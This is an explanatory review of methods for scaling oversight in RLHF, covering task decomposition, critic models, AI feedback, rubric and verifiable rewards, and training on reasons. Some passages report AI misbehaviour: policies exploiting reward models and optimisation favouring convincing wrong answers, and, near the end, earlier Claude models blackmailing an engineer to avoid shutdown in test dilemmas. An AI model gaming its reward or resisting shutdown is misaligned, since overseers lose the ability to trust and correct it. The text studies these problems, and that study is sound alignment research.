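For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models'. The best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but they were much better on average. Reinforcement learning clearly beat SFT at 175 billion parameters and had a smaller advantage at 6 billion.

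The summaries often read like lists of events. Some mistakes arose because the model saw one passage at a time. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand in a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A resentment that builds through small details can also disappear, since no single detail is important enough for a chapter summary. Losses also accumulate from step to step. If each of three steps keeps an important point 90% of the time, the point reaches the final summary about 73% of the time.

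Training on the later steps did not solve these problems. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every step. The last model trained on every step was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Splitting the task let people supervise summaries of books they had not read, but more of this training did not reliably improve the summaries. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question how many other tasks people can divide this way.

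The project helped answer whether feedback is better than imitating *good* human summaries, which the 2020 study had left open. This time the same trained raters wrote the examples and made the comparisons, all on single passages. With a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 examples. But 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 examples, and making a comparison took a third as long as writing an example. Once the policy was fairly good, feedback was therefore a better use of the raters' time than more examples.

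### Models that point out mistakes

A developer can give the rater a list of possible faults instead of dividing the work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 and trained to write such lists for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so they knew what a good critique should mention when they ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the critic with PPO.

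The inserted bugs were important because contractors often disagreed when they ranked critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. Evaluators who did not know the source preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time. For mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, which people found easier to spot, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The researchers estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

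CriticGPT also raised far more false alarms than people did, either by inventing bugs or by complaining about trivial matters. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of these. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, and another scores 1.4 and criticises six. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.0, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With λ at 0.3, they are 2.9 and 3.2, so the longer one does. The researchers did not know which value would produce the best training data for an assistant.

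Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's. Evaluators preferred these critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques about as often.

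The critic was also useful outside programming. It looked for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, and people then reread the answers it flagged. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique revealed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater judged supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of the difference is probably because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

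An early version of the critic gave no significant help on a more difficult test, in which contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct and could not run them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, but used only one critique of each, so they used far more computation to find the programs than to check them. Current critics may do better, especially with more attempts, but the result is a warning for RLHF because optimisation also searches for answers that look convincing.

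McAleese and colleagues did not train an assistant on comparisons made with a critic's help, because running the whole process with and without critics would have been too expensive. They assumed that finding more bugs leads to better training data, but noted that critics could introduce consistent biases. In *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on AI oversight, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also received research guidance from the same model. This help is risky because a model that has misunderstood a question may lead people to sources that support its mistake.

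### Replacing the rater with a model

A model that can criticise answers can also choose between them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this ability to train Anthropic's models to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. People wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

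In the first stage of training, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. It criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle. A pretrained model then went through SFT on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chose the better one according to a principle. These choices trained the reward model used for reinforcement learning.

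The feedback model gave a probability for each option, and the reward model learned from the probabilities instead of a single winner:

loss = −[q log sigmoid(d) + (1 − q) log sigmoid(−d)]

Here q is the probability that answer A is better, and d is A's lead in score. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = q, so a probability of 75% corresponds to a lead of 1.1. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it usually gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. A probability of 99% corresponds to a lead of 4.6, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore kept these probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the lead to 0.41.

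Humans still supplied much of the data. The reward model trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Human evaluators found the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for both, at a similar level of helpfulness. The new assistants also explained their objections instead of refusing with a stock reply.

However, the test favoured the new method, because evaluators had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The raters who made the older human comparisons had no such instruction and had probably rewarded evasion. The experiment shows that a short list of principles can replace a large set of human harm labels, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

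Larger models were more accurate on 438 test comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and reasoning before choosing improved the larger models' accuracy. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Adding more principles did not lower the harmfulness scores of revised answers. Policies could still be overoptimised against AI feedback. Those trained for too long became harsh, or attached phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

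*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly, on three text-generation tasks. People preferred policies trained on AI labels about as often as policies trained on human ones. The method worked even when the labelling model was identical to the policy before reinforcement learning. A model can therefore improve using its own labels, perhaps because it can identify better answers than it usually writes. Scoring answers with the labelling model during reinforcement learning worked better than first training a separate reward model on its choices.

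AI and human labels may not be interchangeable, even though they gave equal results on summaries and dialogue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. That difference would matter more as data grows, because more data averages out random errors but not bias. But the description understates the bias of human raters, who tend to prefer agreement, length and, in OpenAI's 2019 study, copied sentences. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a policy can inherit its judge's flaws, which may grow over repeated rounds of training. The OLMo experiments on sycophancy are an example of such inheritance.

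Recent models show some of these biases. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of research designs that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed the flaw in many pairs, and their choices depended on which design came first. They also favoured specific, openly described and conventional procedures, even when the flaw lay in those features. The paper treats its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real proposals have several weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison. AI labels are therefore least trustworthy on expert work, where human raters also need the most help.

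Developers can use a small number of human labels to correct a biased AI judge, but adding them to the AI labels is not enough. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 70% of the time. Pooling 1,000 human labels with 100,000 AI labels gives 69.9%, so the human labels make almost no difference. Developers could instead use the same 1,000 labels to estimate the ten-point gap and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for the judge's bias and reports that it produced better policies than simple mixing.

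### Several verdicts and written criteria

An ordinary reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so running it twice adds nothing. A generative reward model can reach different verdicts on different runs, and a developer can combine them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, it writes its own principles, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. It was trained to do this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 when it did not.

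The researchers add up the scores from several attempts. If three verdicts give one answer 8, 6 and 8 and another 7, 7 and 7, the first answer wins by 22 to 21, although the second verdict alone would have favoured the other. The researchers also trained a separate "meta" reward model to recognise sound verdicts, and then counted only the half it scored highest.

| Verdicts per prompt | Average over the reward-model benchmarks | With the meta reward model |
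|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Going from one verdict to eight added 2.7 points, or 0.9 per doubling, while going from eight to 32 added 0.4, or 0.2 per doubling. On RewardBench, a vote among 32 verdicts from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a judge with 671 billion parameters, so extra verdicts can substitute for a larger model up to a point.

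Voting removes only mistakes that vary between verdicts. On comparisons with objectively correct answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, rising to 60.4 with 32 votes and 63.2 with the meta reward model. An ordinary reward model with the same base model and compatible training data scored 66.7. Liu and colleagues left using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work. Better benchmark scores may not lead to better policies, since Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that more accurate reasoning judges often trained worse ones.

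Written criteria can also come from people. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, a judge checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies:

reward = (sum of weights of satisfied items) / (sum of all weights)

In a rubric for a question about combining two medicines, naming the dangerous interaction might have a weight of 3, while explaining the dose and advising a call to a pharmacist might each have a weight of 1. An answer that does only the first two earns 4 of the 5 points, a score of 0.8. The rubric turns the judge's task into a series of narrow questions, but anything missing from it earns nothing, so a policy can satisfy every item and still write a poor answer.

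The choice of criteria matters. In an early experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 76.1% of a set of difficult chat comparisons correctly with no principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When it used only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, it reached 77.8%. Selecting those principles required knowing the right answers, so the result shows how much good criteria can help but not how to find them for a new prompt. Notes on what an answer should contain had also slightly helped the Skywork project's human raters. Neither test trained a policy on rubric scores, so neither shows how long a policy could optimise against a rubric before exploiting its gaps.

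### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks a developer needs no judge, because a program can test the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a pretrained model without SFT. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for following the required format. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning, because it had found that policies exploit reward models during long training and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute.

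R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training data needed only questions and correct answers. Without human examples of reasoning, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero's correct answers were not always pleasant to read, and the model sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning that also used preferences. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected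 answers.

The table separates the effects of the two reinforcement learning stages. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge general answers.

| Test | Before reasoning stage | After reasoning stage | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
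| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Checkable rewards greatly improved mathematics scores but did little for chat scores, whereas most of the final stage's gains were in chat. Some of the jump on Arena-Hard may reflect the training data, because the model that judged the 66,000 pairs used the benchmark's prompt format. DeepSeek included the preference reward in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on that reward could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

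Khatri and colleagues studied how far checkable rewards can take a policy, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their S-shaped curve for the score R after computation C is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. The policy has made half of its possible gain at C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, the policy has made 20% of the gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

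With the best recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, meaning that the model would eventually solve about 61% of unseen problems like those in training. The ceiling depended on more than the reward. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Allowing longer answers or using more prompts in each batch also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both changes.

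The ceiling is partly an assumption of the formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the S-shaped curve with one that rises by the same amount each time computation doubles, and both fit the observed part of training runs with an average R² above 0.99. The example with B at 2 shows why, since the first two doublings each add 30 percentage points of the possible gain and only the third adds less. Most runs stop before the curve visibly flattens, so their data cannot show where the ceiling is.

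### Whether the reward or the optimiser sets the limit

These runs suggest, but do not establish, that reinforcement learning scales well and that only an unreliable reward limits RLHF. DeepSeek used the same algorithm, GRPO, for both kinds of reward, but trained for thousands of steps on correct answers and only hundreds on preferences. In a single ByteDance run, performance on tasks checked by a program kept improving after performance on tasks scored by an ordinary reward model had stopped improving. Since the policy and the algorithm were the same, the reward is the most likely explanation. However, the tasks also differed, and creative writing may have less room for measurable improvement than coding.

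Replacing the reward while keeping the task the same would be a better test. Wen and colleagues did this in their study of misleading answers, but bugs reported in its code make the result hard to rely on. Gao and colleagues' experiments, which varied only the proxy reward model, provide sounder evidence that better rewards permit longer training.

But the optimiser can also limit performance. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same reward. Their system used one program to generate answers and another to update the policy, and rounding differences between the two had been distorting the updates. Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling substantially.

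These effects shrank once the rest of the recipe was good. The researchers took their best recipe and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most versions reached a similar ceiling, though some took longer. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 0.02, so small differences in the ceiling could be due to chance. With a reliable reward, then, a poor optimiser can hold a policy back, but no single choice mattered much once the main faults were fixed.

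Even a perfect reward gives the policy nothing to learn from if all its answers to a prompt earn the same score. If a policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples 16 answers, all 16 will be wrong 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ = 0.85). Every answer's score then equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. At a success rate of 20%, this happens only 3% of the time. What the policy learned in pretraining therefore limits what reinforcement learning can add. Hou and colleagues also found that a reward model improved reasoning more with best-of-n than with PPO, so the reward model's inaccuracy is not the only obstacle in RLHF.

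More importantly, many requests have no checkable answer. Tasks that a program can easily mark were only a small part of what InstructGPT's customers wanted. For tasks such as writing, where reliable rewards are hard to construct, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated data for supervised fine-tuning and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A better optimiser would still need a reliable reward, and would exploit the flaws in a bad one sooner.

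Checkable tasks also have qualities that the check does not measure. Comparing final answers does not test whether the explanation is clear or even valid, and a program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in the intended language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. The developers had to judge for themselves how much correctness to give up for readability.

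### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Every method so far rewards or corrects answers to particular prompts, but an assistant will also meet situations outside its training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied one failure in such situations at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models, when given fictional dilemmas, sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *How Anthropic aligns its models* attributes the behaviour to pretraining, and notes that RLHF on ordinary chat had not covered a model acting on its own with software tools.

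According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to such dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and including the ethical reasoning behind those responses reduced it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why, reduced misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

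These experiments concern one kind of misbehaviour in older models, and they did not compare written reasons with additional human comparisons.
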